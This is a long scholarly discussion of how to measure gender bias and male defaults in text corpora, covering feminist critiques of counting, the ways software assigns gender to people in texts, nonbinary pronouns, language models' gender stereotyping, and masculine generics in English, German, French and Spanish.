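The stricter standard is better here because a formula can contain a baseline that nobody has defended. Ghosh and Wilson quote a formula from a paper on image search that defines gender bias as the normalised absolute difference between the numbers of images of each gender. Applied to mentions in the invented newspaper and divided by their total, the formula gives |3,000 − 7,000| / 10,000 = 0.4. The score is zero only if women and men appear equally often, so anyone who uses the formula has chosen parity as the baseline. Because the difference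 is absolute, a newspaper in which women received 70% of the mentions would also score 0.4, though it would hardly attract the same complaint.

### Whether counting fixes the categories

Even with a clear definition, counting women and men is open to a more basic objection, that the researcher has already accepted the division feminist theory set out to question. Mandell (2019), in *Gender and Cultural Analytics*, raises this objection to studies that sort texts into "male" and "female" and report the differences between the two groups as facts about gender. Feminist scholars of the 1980s promoted the word "gender" to show that ideas of what a woman is change over time. Mandell thinks the sorting treats those ideas as fixed again.

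Sorting also more or less guarantees a finding. Mandell borrows an example from the critic Ben Merriman, in which researchers who divided novelists into long-nosed and short-nosed groups would find statistically significant differences between the groups' novels. If they tested 1,000 words at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would differ significantly by chance alone.

Mandell's main examples concern the gender of authors, but the same difficulty arises with characters. In *Macroanalysis*, Matthew Jockers called gender a strong signal in the style of novels. His software identified an author's gender correctly 80% of the time and a novel's genre only 67% of the time. Mandell points out that the software chose between two genders but among eleven genres. Random guessing would be right half the time for gender and about 9% for genre, so the software beat chance by a factor of 1.6 for gender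 and more than seven for genre.

That comparison is a little unfair to Jockers, since accuracy can be at most twice chance when there are only two options. A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the software achieved. For gender this is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 60%, and for genre it is (67 − 9) / (100 − 9), or 64%. By this measure the two signals are about equally strong, so the raw percentages are still misleading.

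Gender and genre are hard to separate. Jan Rybicki wanted to identify the gender of 12 anonymous authors in a library of early women's fiction. He tried two existing lists of "male" and "female" words, one of them from Jockers, but neither could sort his novels. He then made a new list and removed some authors the software had trouble classifying, including William Godwin, a man who wrote sentimental novels. At Mandell's request, Rybicki also analyzed Mary Wollstonecraft. Her novels came out closest to Godwin's and her essays closest to Samuel Johnson's. At least in this small test, the software was grouping texts by genre more than by gender.

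Mandell establishes that a reliable difference between two groups does not show that the division into those groups was sensible. But a count that assumes a gender binary can still provide evidence that the binary is weakening. The model that Underwood and colleagues trained had to label every character a woman or a man, and it did so less accurately for more recent fiction. Mandell cites related work by Underwood and Bamman with approval. A model with only two labels can't, however, discover a third group.

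Mandell still wants feminists to count. Feminist sociologists largely turned away from statistics in the 1980s, and Mandell thinks quantitative sociology got worse as a result. She wants researchers to add categories, such as "women writing as men" and "men writing as women", and rerun the analysis to see what changes.

D'Ignazio and Klein (2020), in *Data Feminism*, share her doubts about the gender binary but put more weight on what counting can reveal. Many inequalities are invisible to the people who suffer from them, because each person sees only her own case. When two film scholars set out to count the women in the British film industry, they met a woman screenwriter who did not know that only one in five screenwriters was a woman. She explained that screenwriters never get to meet each other. D'Ignazio and Klein quote the sociologist Ann Oakley, who wrote that without quantitative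 research "it is difficult to distinguish between personal experience and collective oppression."

They add that anyone who wants data has to classify people, since information must go into some kind of category before a computer can process it. Extra categories don't help if the analysis later merges them. In 2014 Facebook expanded its list of genders from two to more than 50, but the researcher Rena Bivens found that the company still reduced every user to male or female internally, for advertisers. A corpus researcher does much the same by labeling characters in ten ways and then publishing one figure for women and one for men.

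The example of the screenwriters shows that a count can reveal a pattern that the people in it could not see. Screen credits are easier to count than passive characters, though, because credits are a matter of record.

Moretti took on a harder case, Hegel's theory of tragedy, to see whether counting could contradict a theorist. Hegel held that the opponents in a tragedy stand for rival values and express them when they confront each other. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, Antigone stands for the family and Creon for the state. Moretti looked for each character's most distinctive words, those with the highest ratio of actual to expected uses, given how much the character speaks. Antigone's included "brother", "marriage" and "tomb", while Creon's included verbs he would use to give orders, such as "let", "take" and "tell". This suggested that Hegel had made Creon too high-minded, but other critics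 had already said so.

Moretti then realised that he had counted what Antigone and Creon said to everybody, while Hegel's claim was about confrontations. He repeated the count using only the passages in which they speak to each other. The lists shrank to "gods", "son", "power" and "corpse" for her, and "death", "woman" and "evil" for him. In these passages, the two mostly trade single lines, repeating and denying each other's words. Antigone explains her values more fully elsewhere, for instance to her sister and the chorus. Moretti concluded that Hegel was right about the conflict and the values, but wrong to think that the conflict brings out the values.

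Moretti's word lists are a good example of how a count can lead a theorist back to the text with a better question. They are weaker evidence that counting is necessary, because the lists are tiny, a careful reader could have noticed the same thing, and Moretti declines to judge whether the conclusion required any measurement. He also passes over the word "woman" in Creon's list, where a feminist critic would probably have started. Underwood and colleagues' study of 104,000 works of fiction is much better evidence for patterns that no reader could see, since nobody could read all of those works.

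Moretti argues in a footnote that Hegel's theory would have kept its value even if nobody could have turned it into counts. But he thinks that researchers who operationalise a theory too broadly lose the chance to prove it wrong. Both points apply to feminist linguistics. Mills's analysis of "So have you women finished gossiping?" does not depend on how often people ask that question. "Women are portrayed as passive" does depend on frequency, because it is a claim about what usually happens. A researcher who lets "passive" mean any of four things will probably find one that supports the claim.

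## Deciding who in the text is a woman or a man

A program that measures gender bias in a newspaper has to work out which mentions refer to women and which to men, and every later figure depends on how well it does so. This is hard even in a short news item: "Dr Robin Hale operated on the mayor's wife on Monday. She said on Tuesday that all had gone well." The item mentions three people, but only the wife's gender is clear. The surgeon and the mayor could each be a woman or a man, and "she" could be the surgeon or the wife.

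### Four kinds of gender

"Gender" itself has several meanings here. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, separate four that researchers often run together:

- Grammatical gender is a class of nouns with which other words have to agree. Spanish has it, and English generally doesn't.
- Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs". It doesn't require a real person, since "every son loves his parents" is about no son in particular.
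- Referential gender is the gender that a text gives to a particular person, in English mostly through "he" and "she".
- Social gender is a person's place in society as a woman, a man or neither, including what other people expect of them. Many people who hear "my cousin is a librarian" picture a woman, though no word in the sentence is feminine.

All four kinds of gender can differ for one person. A Spanish reviewer of a drag show might call its star "el ídolo" (the idol) and then "ella" (she), though the star may live as a man offstage. The noun "ídolo" is grammatically masculine even when it refers to a woman, and it has no lexical gender.

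A corpus count records at most the gender that the text gives people, but readers will usually take it as a count of women and men in the social sense. Cao and Daumé examined about 150 language technology papers that mention gender. Of the 27 that dealt with both linguistic and social gender, only three distinguished between them.

### What each method misses

The easiest method is to count "he" and "she". Devinney and colleagues consider pronouns one of the better signs of gender in English. In the item about the surgeon, this method finds one woman and nobody else. *The Gender Gap Tracker* (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that counts the women and men whom seven Canadian news outlets quote each day. The team first tried to identify gender from pronouns, but this was unreliable because articles name some people without using a pronoun for them. The generic "he"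 causes the opposite problem because counting it can add men who don't exist.

Counting gendered nouns would add the mayor's wife, who may or may not be the same woman as "she". Many texts contain few such nouns. Of the Wikipedia passages that Cao and Daumé tested, 49% had a noun such as "sister" and 3% had a title such as "Mrs". The lists of nouns can also include words that don't refer to people. According to Devinney and colleagues, several research teams have used a list that includes "uterus" and "testosterone", so a medical article could add to the counts without mentioning a woman or a man.

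Lists of first names can help classify people whom the text mentions without a gendered pronoun or noun. These lists often come from official records, which show the sex most commonly registered with each name at birth. They are less reliable for names like "Robin", which is given to both women and men, and "Jean", which is usually a man's name in French and a woman's in English. Chinese given names written in the Roman alphabet often reveal little about gender. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) therefore left out authors with the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames. This is standard practice, but it means that the results cover few Chinese or Korean scientists.

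Name-based tools also make more mistakes about women. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) cites a 2023 test on scholars in which errors were 3.5 times more common for women than for men. Language models can now guess gender from names, but researchers may still discard the uncertainty in the guesses. In *Science under Threat?* (2026), a model sorted authors' names into "male", "mostly male", "mostly female", "female" and "impossible to know". The researchers then merged "mostly female" with "female" and "mostly male" with "male", and treated "impossible to know" as missing data.

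A program can instead look up a full name in a biographical database such as Wikidata, which records the gender of public figures. This works well for a prime minister, but not for someone like Robin Hale, who has no entry and could be confused with a famous person of the same name. Torabi Asr and colleagues checked the 100 women and 100 men whom the outlets quoted most each month, and found that only 0.1% of about 195,000 quotes had the wrong gender. Most of the mistakes among the men were names that didn't belong to people, such as the investment firm Raymond James and the travel agency Thomas Cook. The error rate is probably higher for everyone else, because the most quoted people are the easiest to look up.

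Only coreference resolution software, which works out which names and pronouns refer to the same person, is designed to determine whether "she" is the surgeon or the patient. It relies heavily on gender. Cao and Daumé gave five systems passages with one pronoun and two possible names, and accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns. Using gender is reasonable in "John and Mary visited her mother", where "her" is probably Mary, but earlier tests had found that such systems also rely on stereotypes about jobs, which makes them risky for research on stereotypes. If the software wrongly links "she" to a nurse rather than a surgeon because nurses are usually women, it will overcount female nurses and undercount female surgeons. A measure of agency would also credit the surgeon's actions to the wrong person.

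### When software misses more women than men

Suppose a text has 300 mentions of women and 700 of men, and software finds 80% of the mentions of women and 95% of the mentions of men. It counts 240 mentions of women and 665 of men, so the measured female share is 26.5% (240 of 905) instead of 30%. If the software had found 80% of both, the share would have been right (240 of 800). The bias therefore comes from the difference between the two detection rates, and it can occur even when both are high. For a true female share *p* and detection rates *w* for women and *m* for men, the measured share is *pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

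Counting women as men lowers their share more than leaving them out does. If the 60 missing women are counted as men, the share of women falls to 240 of 965, or 24.9%.

A researcher who checks a sample by hand can estimate both rates and divide the counts by them to correct the bias, which gives 240 / 0.80 = 300 and 665 / 0.95 = 700. This works only if the rates hold for the rest of the corpus, and rates estimated from political news may not apply to the sports pages.

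Torabi Asr and colleagues had people annotate 98 articles to check their system. The system found 64.6% of the women quoted and 76.5% of the men. The annotators counted 1,442 women and 3,809 men, so women made up 27.5% of the people quoted. The system counted 1,104 women and 3,346 men, which put the share of women at 24.8%.

For people mentioned in the articles, whether quoted or not, the gap in detection was about as large (77.6% for women and 92.1% for men), yet the female share barely changed, from 25.7% to 25.2%. The software had also mistaken other things, such as place names, for people, and these errors happened to offset the women it missed. Because an accurate share can hide many errors, researchers should report how many people of each gender their software missed and how many it wrongly added.

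### Singular "they" and nonbinary people

This stage mostly leaves out nonbinary people, whose gender is not simply woman or man. Some use "they" and some use newer pronouns such as "xe". *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia and found over 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and 4.9 million of "they", mostly plural. "Xe" appeared about 4,500 times, usually not as a pronoun.

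Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, divides "they" into three types: plural, generic singular ("any expert worth their salt") and specific singular ("Judith Butler defended their stance"). Hartmann asked 73 people and more than 40 language model set-ups to sort 174 examples from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right. A majority vote of 48 human annotators got 86.2%, although one student reached 95.7% on a smaller set. Kimi K3 made no mistakes on plurals and did worst on the specific singular. Hartmann estimates that it would be 98.6% accurate on ordinary text, where most uses are plural. Overall accuracy could be that high even if most of the remaining mistakes concerned nonbinary people.

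Even if every "they" were sorted correctly, the result wouldn't be a count of nonbinary people. "They" can also refer to a lawyer whose gender is unknown, and Hartmann deliberately puts that lawyer in the same category as Butler. Some nonbinary people also use other pronouns. Of the 19 whom Dev and colleagues surveyed, 84% used "they", 26% used "she" and 16% used "he", and about a third used more than one set.

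Lists of names do even worse. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) labelled the gender of 5,670 computer science academics by name and had people judge the unclear cases. The researchers tuned the method until the name-based labels contained no mistakes about anyone who had reported being a woman or a man, but it was wrong about all 15 scholars who had reported being nonbinary. The human judges had recognised three of them as nonbinary, but the program had already assigned them a gender by name.

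A pronoun count treats a trans woman as a woman if the text calls her "she". If a newspaper calls her "he", the right label depends on the bias being measured. A count of the women the newspaper quotes should include her, but a study of how it treats trans women also needs to record the "he". The systems that Cao and Daumé tested could not flag such misgendering. On 95 documents, most by or about trans people, the systems found at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she", about 90% of "they" and 13% of newer pronouns.

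### How language models handle gender

Researchers may also use a language model to summarise or label texts before counting, and the model can add gender that the original texts don't state. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 640 short texts by 100 native English speakers. Each text was about a person identified by name, job, title or family relationship, and used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. In April 2025 the team asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text, once as journalism and once as humour.

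When the original had "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it had "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. They made nurses women and doctors men, and they made people in neutral jobs men more often than women. Gemini took a singular "they" for a plural and changed a new neighbour called Mr Jackson into "the Jacksons". In another text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o made Eli a woman. A model like this would probably make the mayor in the hospital item a man.

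Titles and family terms produced the most errors, but some of these are debatable. Kotek and colleagues count it as misgendering when a model changes "they" to "she" for a Mrs Thompson. "Mrs" has female lexical gender, so the model had conflicting clues. The results for jobs are better evidence of stereotyping, because a term like "social worker" has no lexical gender.

In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) gave 16 models the start of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and measured the probability of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". They used ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female, and compared the results with the probabilities of 47 random nouns.

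In *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025), no model ranked another ending above both "a man" and "a woman". Several models gave some of the other gender terms a lower probability than the typical random noun. For example, "pepperoni" often got a higher probability than "genderqueer". The team also scored how strongly each model tied male characteristics to men and female ones to women. The score rose from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral, one of the largest, and its rank correlation with model size was 0.89.

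The link between testosterone and men is weak evidence of prejudice, because most people with high testosterone are men and larger models are better at predicting what people write. The comparison with pepperoni is more worrying. However, rare words get low probabilities whatever they mean, and Hafner and colleagues chose the nouns by length without matching them for frequency.

In a second test, with 110 illnesses, the models linked trans and nonbinary terms to mental illness more than to physical illness, relative to "a man". The team didn't compare this with medical data, so the result doesn't separate prejudice from accurate reports of distress. Still, a researcher who uses such a model to sort people should expect it to label nearly everyone a woman or a man. Many word embedding measures have a similar limit, because they place every word on one line from male to female.

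### Race and gender together

Even a count that finds every woman can hide how a newspaper treats some of them. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for the way racism, sexism and other kinds of disadvantage combine. One of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had long employed women, but those women were white. It would not consider discrimination against Black women as a separate claim.

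Scoring race and gender separately can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a newspaper mentions 1,000 people, all of them Black or white, and describes 100 of them as angry.

| Group | Mentions | Described as angry | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| All men | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| All Black people | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All white people | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| White men | 630 | 69 | 11% |
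| White women | 270 | 21 | 8% |
| Black men | 70 | 1 | 1% |
| Black women | 30 | 9 | 30% |

The separate scores for gender and race show no difference, yet the newspaper describes Black women as angry three times as often as average. Devinney and colleagues found in their survey that papers covering several kinds of bias almost always analyse each one separately, so those papers could easily miss this pattern.

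The table also shows why researchers avoid crossing categories. Only 30 of the 1,000 mentions are of Black women, so the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from about 17% to 48%, compared with 9% to 14% for white men. The interval for Black women should be even wider if the 30 mentions are of only three or four women. Splitting those mentions into three age groups would leave about ten in each. A larger corpus is the obvious way to get more mentions.

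Race is also hard to identify, since English pronouns don't show it and newspapers seldom say that someone is white. Guessing from surnames works badly for married women. About eight in ten American women married to men have taken their husband's surname, according to a survey cited in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026), so a guess based on surname is often a guess about the husband's race. First names can help for comparing groups. Devinney and colleagues note that some are strongly associated with Black or white American women of a particular generation, but relying on those names leaves out everyone with a less distinctive one.

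### When two categories are enough

Small samples are also the best argument for sometimes counting only women and men. If a newspaper archive mentions four nonbinary people, a percentage based on them is weak evidence of how newspapers treat nonbinary people in general. Adding people of unknown gender makes the group larger but harder to interpret. Torabi Asr and colleagues do this with their "other" category, though they acknowledge that their terms simplify a complex reality. Their main finding, that the outlets quoted about three men for every woman, doesn't depend on that category.

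Devinney and colleagues accept this kind of limit when researchers explain why they could not do more. They cite one team that could not easily handle singular "they" and found too few examples of other nonbinary pronouns in its data. They are less impressed by a paper that recommends including nonbinary people in future work but defines bias as prejudice towards "one gender over the other", a definition that excludes them.

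Researchers can sometimes remove this limit by collecting more text. In an earlier study of news, Devinney and colleagues planned a third category for people who were neither women nor men. They noticed early on that it mostly contained groups of women and men together, so they collected more text from another source that included enough nonbinary people to analyse.

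## Measuring women's presence, male defaults and word order

Once a program has classified mentions as referring to women or men, the simplest measure of androcentrism is the female share of gendered mentions. This share is *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the number of mentions of women and *M* the number of mentions of men. Some researchers instead report the ratio *M*:*F*, which carries the same information. A ratio of 4:1 is a female share of 20%.

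The share doesn't show what the women are doing, or whether the writer treats them as typical people or as exceptions. A newspaper could reach 50% by printing more crime reports with female victims. The formula also leaves out every mention of a person whose gender the text doesn't indicate, such as "the doctor" in an article that never uses a pronoun for that doctor. In some texts these are more than half of all mentions, and the conclusion can depend on whether the researcher includes them.

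### Animal stories with few females

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), a study of stories by language models, shows how much this choice matters. The team gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go to the river, the farm, the kitchen or the store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and nothing indicated its gender. The team collected 23,800 completions and used coreference software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal. They compared these with 1,327 completions by people, mostly readers of the data journalism site The Pudding, who had seen almost the same opening, but always with the river as the destination.

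| | Models, all settings | Models, river only | People, river only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 40.6% | 31.6% | 39.9% |
| Feminine | 2.2% | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| Neutral or no pronoun | 57.2% | 65.6% | 46.7% |
| Female share of gendered characters | 5% | 8% | 25% |

The first three rows use all stories as the denominator, so they show how often a child hearing these stories would meet a female animal: about once in 46 stories by the models and once in seven or eight by people. The last row counts only gendered characters (513 of 10,186 for the models), so it shows which gender writers favored when they gave the animal one. Both measures are needed because the last row doesn't show that the models usually gave the animal no gender, and the first row alone would suggest that the models and people were about equally biased.

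Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but this figure compares the models' stories in all four settings with people's stories about the river. When only river stories are compared, the models were about five times less likely to do so. The river stories also count against the team's suggestion that neutrality amplifies the presence of male characters, because the models wrote 21% fewer male animals than people did, as well as 79% fewer female animals.

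It is not clear that neutrality removed the females. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, at 85%, but 22% of its gendered animals were female, which is close to the figure for people. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were the least neutral, and only about 3% of their gendered animals were female. Mistral Medium fits the team's account better, since it was the second most neutral and wrote just nine females in 4,200 stories. The six models show no consistent pattern, so a model's neutrality is a poor guide to how it divides the remaining characters between male and female.

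The team suspects that developers trained the models to prefer neutral language to avoid bias. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis, because researchers can test most of these models only from the outside. Some of the neutrality may also arise because English speakers often call an animal "it". Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal. Repeating the experiment with human characters, who aren't normally called "it", would help to separate the two explanations.

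The share of females also varies widely between animals. More than half of the females were cats, while only eight of 3,400 bears were female. Children's books have a similar pattern. According to UW News, an earlier study by Walsh of 300 popular titles found that most common animals were usually male, while cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female.

Software errors are unlikely to explain the result, because the team hand-checked the stories labelled neutral or without a pronoun, where most of the missed female characters would have been. The team's first check, a random sample of 200 stories, would have included only about four with female characters, too few to show how often the software missed them.

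### Finding the generic "he"

To keep the generic "he" from inflating the count of men, a program has to distinguish "A programmer must always carry his laptop to work" from "John, a programmer, always carries his laptop to work". Both sentences contain "programmer" and "his", but the pronoun is generic only in the first.

Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, tried a simple rule that looks for "a", then an occupation, then a gendered pronoun later in the sentence. The rule also catches the sentence about John. They combined 1,156 occupations with the pronouns and searched Google for the combinations. They found that questions such as "How often does a programmer update his skills?" were more often generic, since people who ask them usually have nobody in particular in mind. Nine annotators then labelled 700 of the retrieved sentences, covering 29 occupations.

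The annotators' agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Doughman and Khreich took this to mean that the sentences were clear and unambiguous, a somewhat favourable reading, since researchers often want at least 0.8. They also say the search had high recall, meaning it missed few generic pronouns, but they had no count of the ones it missed. The rule can't find "Everyone should bring his own lunch", which has no occupation, or a "he" whose noun is in the previous sentence. Because the rule misses such cases and Doughman and Khreich favoured questions, their collection can't show how common the generic "he" is, though it can help to train software.

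They enlarged the collection by changing pronouns. A sentence with "his/her", which they label as avoiding bias, became one biased sentence with "his" and another with "her". Software trained on such sentences might learn to flag "his" and accept "his/her" without learning to work out whom the pronoun refers to. The method also treats a generic "she" and a generic "he" for a programmer as equally biased, though grammar books never prescribed "she" to cover men as well as women.

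A list of 145 terms covers words such as "chairman" and "cameraman". It began with 86 terms from a United Nations guide. Word embeddings were used to find similar words, those containing a gendered string such as "man" were kept, and a person checked the results. The list works well for "mankind", which almost never refers to one man, but less well for "chairman", which may accurately describe the man who chairs the meeting. A second list has about 500 newer coinages like "man-tini". These reverse the usual male default, because "man-tini" implies that the ordinary martini is for women.

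The generic "he" also seems to be getting rarer in English. *The Extinction of Masculine Generics* (2012) found signs that pronoun use was less sexist in its most recent sample than in one from 1990. As the generic use becomes rarer, a larger share of a rule's matches will be false ones like John, unless the rule improves.

### What readers take "he" to mean

Counting the generic "he" is only worthwhile if the pronoun affects readers or reflects something about writers. The psychologist Wendy Martyna ran some of the best-known experiments on this in the late 1970s. In one, she asked people to complete sentences that called for a pronoun. Allen, in *Generic Pronoun Choice as a Measure of 'Concrete' Behavioural Intent*, gives the results for 400 people. In sentences about neutral subjects, 65% chose "he", 5% chose "she" and 30% chose an alternative such as "they" or "he and she". For typically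 male subjects, 96% chose "he", and for typically female subjects, 87% chose "she".

The last figure is the most informative. If "he" really covered everyone, people would use it as readily for a babysitter of unknown sex as for an engineer, but most switched to "she" for the babysitter. Donald MacKay, whose objection Allen reports, argued that people in such experiments draw on what they know about who does which job. This would explain the switch, but not why people preferred "he" to "she" by 13 to 1 for neutral subjects. They may have pictured a man or just followed the rule they learned at school.

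Another of Martyna's experiments tested how people understand "he" rather than how they use it. *Sex Bias in Visual Images Evoked by Generics* (Wilson and Ng, 1988) recounts that she showed college students a sentence with a generic "he" and a picture of a female, and asked whether the picture applied to the sentence. When the picture came after the sentence, 20% said it did not, and when the two appeared together, 40% did. Most students accepted that "he" could include a woman, but a large minority did not, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the word is neutral.

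Wilson and Ng weren't sure that such answers revealed what people had pictured. They showed 48 students in New Zealand a sentence and flashed photographs of faces too briefly for the students to recognise the sex reliably. Half of the students read masculine sentences, such as "At university a student can study whatever he wants". The others read feminine ones, such as the same sentence with "she". Each student saw four female and four male faces. Students who read masculine sentences reported an average of 4.62 male faces, and those who read feminine sentences reported 3.66.

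The difference suggests that the sentences influenced what people saw. But the experiment had no neutral sentence, such as one with "they", so it can't show how much of the male excess came from "he" and how much from a habit of seeing unclear faces as male. One of the masculine sentences was "All men are created equal", so the effect may have come partly from "men". Nine of the 24 students who read masculine sentences said they had thought of both sexes.

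A writer's use of "he" is poor evidence of their opinions, even if the word suggests a man to readers. About seven years after Martyna published the results of her sentence-completion test, Allen repeated it with 44 students. Allen also asked them whether they wanted to change an inscription that used "man" and "him" for everyone. Of the 20 women who mostly chose traditional pronouns, 17 wanted to change the inscription.

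### Whether "people" means men

"He" may outnumber "she" in a corpus because the writers mention more men or because they use "he" for everyone. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, avoided this ambiguity by comparing the contexts of words instead of their frequency. If writers treat men as the default human beings, they should use "person" and "humanity" in contexts more like those of "man" than those of "woman".

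The team made lists of 30 words for people, 38 for women and 36 for men, and took the embeddings from a model trained on more than 630 billion words of web text. They calculated the average cosine similarity of each word for people to the words for women and to the words for men.

The similarity to the words for men was higher by 0.017 on average. This is tiny compared with the similarity of "scientist" to "researcher" (0.767) or even to "smart" (0.204). But the scores for different words also varied little, so the gap is almost half a standard deviation (0.465), which researchers usually call a medium effect. In earlier research, the association of science with men and the arts with women had an effect size of 1.24.

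The team then tested 538 words for traits and 252 verbs for what people do. Both sets were closer to the words for men, though the effects were smaller (0.29 and 0.26). Words for men were about as close to stereotypically feminine traits, such as "compassionate", as to stereotypically masculine ones, such as "brave", while words for women were closer to the feminine traits. This fits androcentrism better than it fits a simple pair of stereotypes, because men appear with the full range of human traits and women with a narrower one. A common embedding test of bias can't reveal this asymmetry, because it reports only the difference between the scores for men and women.

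Words for men were not significantly more common than words for women in this corpus. A researcher who only counted them would have found nearly equal numbers and might have concluded that the corpus had no male bias. Writers can therefore mention women as often as men and still treat men as the standard case.

The result held when Bailey and colleagues used a different set of embeddings, when they analyzed biomedical texts, and when they dropped generic words such as "he" and "man" from the list of words for men. The generic "he" may still cause part of the effect, because dropping it from the list doesn't remove it from the text. "Person" could still resemble "guy" because writers use "he" near both. The team accepts that masculine generics could strengthen the bias, and suggests comparing English with languages that have more of them.

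### Languages with masculine nouns

In German, French and Spanish, masculine nouns for people can also refer to people in general. The German "Wissenschaftler" can mean male scientists or scientists in general, while "Wissenschaftlerinnen" nearly always means women. The masculine form seems to influence readers even when they know it can include women. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment with sentences such as "The social workers were walking through the station", each followed by a sentence that mentioned some of the women or men in the group. French and German readers took longer to accept the second sentence when it mentioned women, even for typically female jobs such as beautician. English readers, whose nouns have no masculine form, followed the stereotype of the job instead.

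Some critics of gender-inclusive German say that it makes texts long and hard to read. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language*, measured how much text inclusive language would change. Two annotators read 261 press texts, 184 from the news agency DPA and 77 from three magazines, and marked every word that an inclusive version would have to replace. Both marked 887 words, 799 of them nouns, but the percentage affected depends on which words are counted in the total.

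| Unit | Share that would change |
|---|---|
| All words | 0.95% |
| Words that refer to people | 10% |
| Nouns for people | 25% |
| Texts (at least one change) | 62% |

The first figure is the right one for the argument about readability. It counts only words on which the annotators agreed, but if a tenth of the roughly 2,500 words they disagreed about also had to change, it would still be only 1.2%. Added length differs from this figure and depends on the form used. Paired forms such as "Wissenschaftlerinnen und Wissenschaftler" turn one word into three, so using them every time would make a text about 2% longer. The form with an asterisk, "Wissenschaftler\*innen", adds no words.

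The third figure is the better measure of androcentrism because it shows how often writers who mention people use a masculine noun for people of any or unknown gender. The share of all words is low mainly because most words in a newspaper don't refer to anybody.

The study also shows why a program should not count every masculine noun as a man. Generic masculines made up 25% of the nouns for people, and masculines for particular men made up 23%, so the program would be wrong about half the time. The error would vary with the source, because masculines for particular men were 36% of the nouns for people in the agency's reports but 9% in the magazines. One magazine article introduced Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman as "die Psychologen", a masculine plural for a woman and a man. Where the context made gender clear, 19% of the references in the agency's texts were to women, compared with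 53% in the magazines, one of which, Brigitte, is a women's magazine.

Müller-Spitzer and colleagues used human annotators because software could not yet tell generic masculines from specific ones. Researchers have found two ways to analyse larger collections despite this limitation.

One way to handle masculine generics, such as the Spanish plural "doctores", is to count them all as male. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find the nouns and pronouns in Spanish text, decide which referred to people, and identify their grammatical gender. In four widely used datasets, masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by between 4:1 and 6:1, so feminine words made up 14% to 20% of these words. The researchers deliberately counted generic plurals as male, arguing that using the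 masculine this way makes women less visible.

That position is reasonable, but the resulting ratio combines how often a text mentions women and men with how often it uses masculine nouns generically. Suppose a text has 100 feminine nouns for women, 100 masculine nouns for men and 300 generic uses of the masculine plural "doctores". The ratio of masculine to feminine nouns is 4:1, though the text mentions particular women and men equally often. If the writer replaced each "doctores" with "doctoras y doctores", the ratio would become 1:1 without mentioning anyone new. English translations of the same datasets had ratios between 1:1 and 3.5:1, but this isn't a fair comparison of the languages, because the method that Derner and colleagues describe for English counts only 18 words, such as "he" and "girls", and leaves out "doctors".

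The other way is to remove texts in which a masculine noun might refer to a particular man. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) filtered collections of French prompts and responses, discarding any that contained people's names. They also discarded prompts with phrases such as "my student" or "this student", or with the pronoun "qui" ("who"), which invites an answer about a particular person. They then gave the remaining prompts to six language models and looked for masculine generics in the responses.

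About 79% of the responses contained this bias when the prompt had a masculine generic, compared with about 28% when it didn't. The models may have copied the user's wording. But prompts that mention people are also more likely to get answers about people, while an answer about how to boil an egg may not mention anyone, so the comparison overstates the effect of wording. The filter also leaves mostly general questions and advice, so the figures don't apply to news or fiction.

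Instead of a single number, Doyen and Todirascu calculate three shares of the nouns for people: masculine generics, inclusive forms such as "il ou elle" ("he or she"), and neutral nouns such as "personne" ("person"). They rank one model above another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. This avoids having to decide how many neutral nouns make up for one masculine generic, but some models can't be ranked against each other.

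The German figure of 0.95% probably doesn't hold for French. *From gender star to schwa* (Westveer, 2026) compares a recent German novel that uses non-binary inclusive language with its French translation. The inclusive forms in the German were mainly nouns and an indefinite pronoun, while those in the French also included adjectives, determiners and more kinds of pronoun, because more French words have to agree with the noun.

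### Husbands before wives

Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues report in *Die Herausbildung neuer Routinen der Personenreferenz* that masculine generics have declined in German Christmas and New Year addresses since 1995. Speakers increasingly use pairs such as "Mitbürgerinnen und Mitbürger" (female and male fellow citizens). These pairs make women visible, but speakers still have to put either the female or the male form first.

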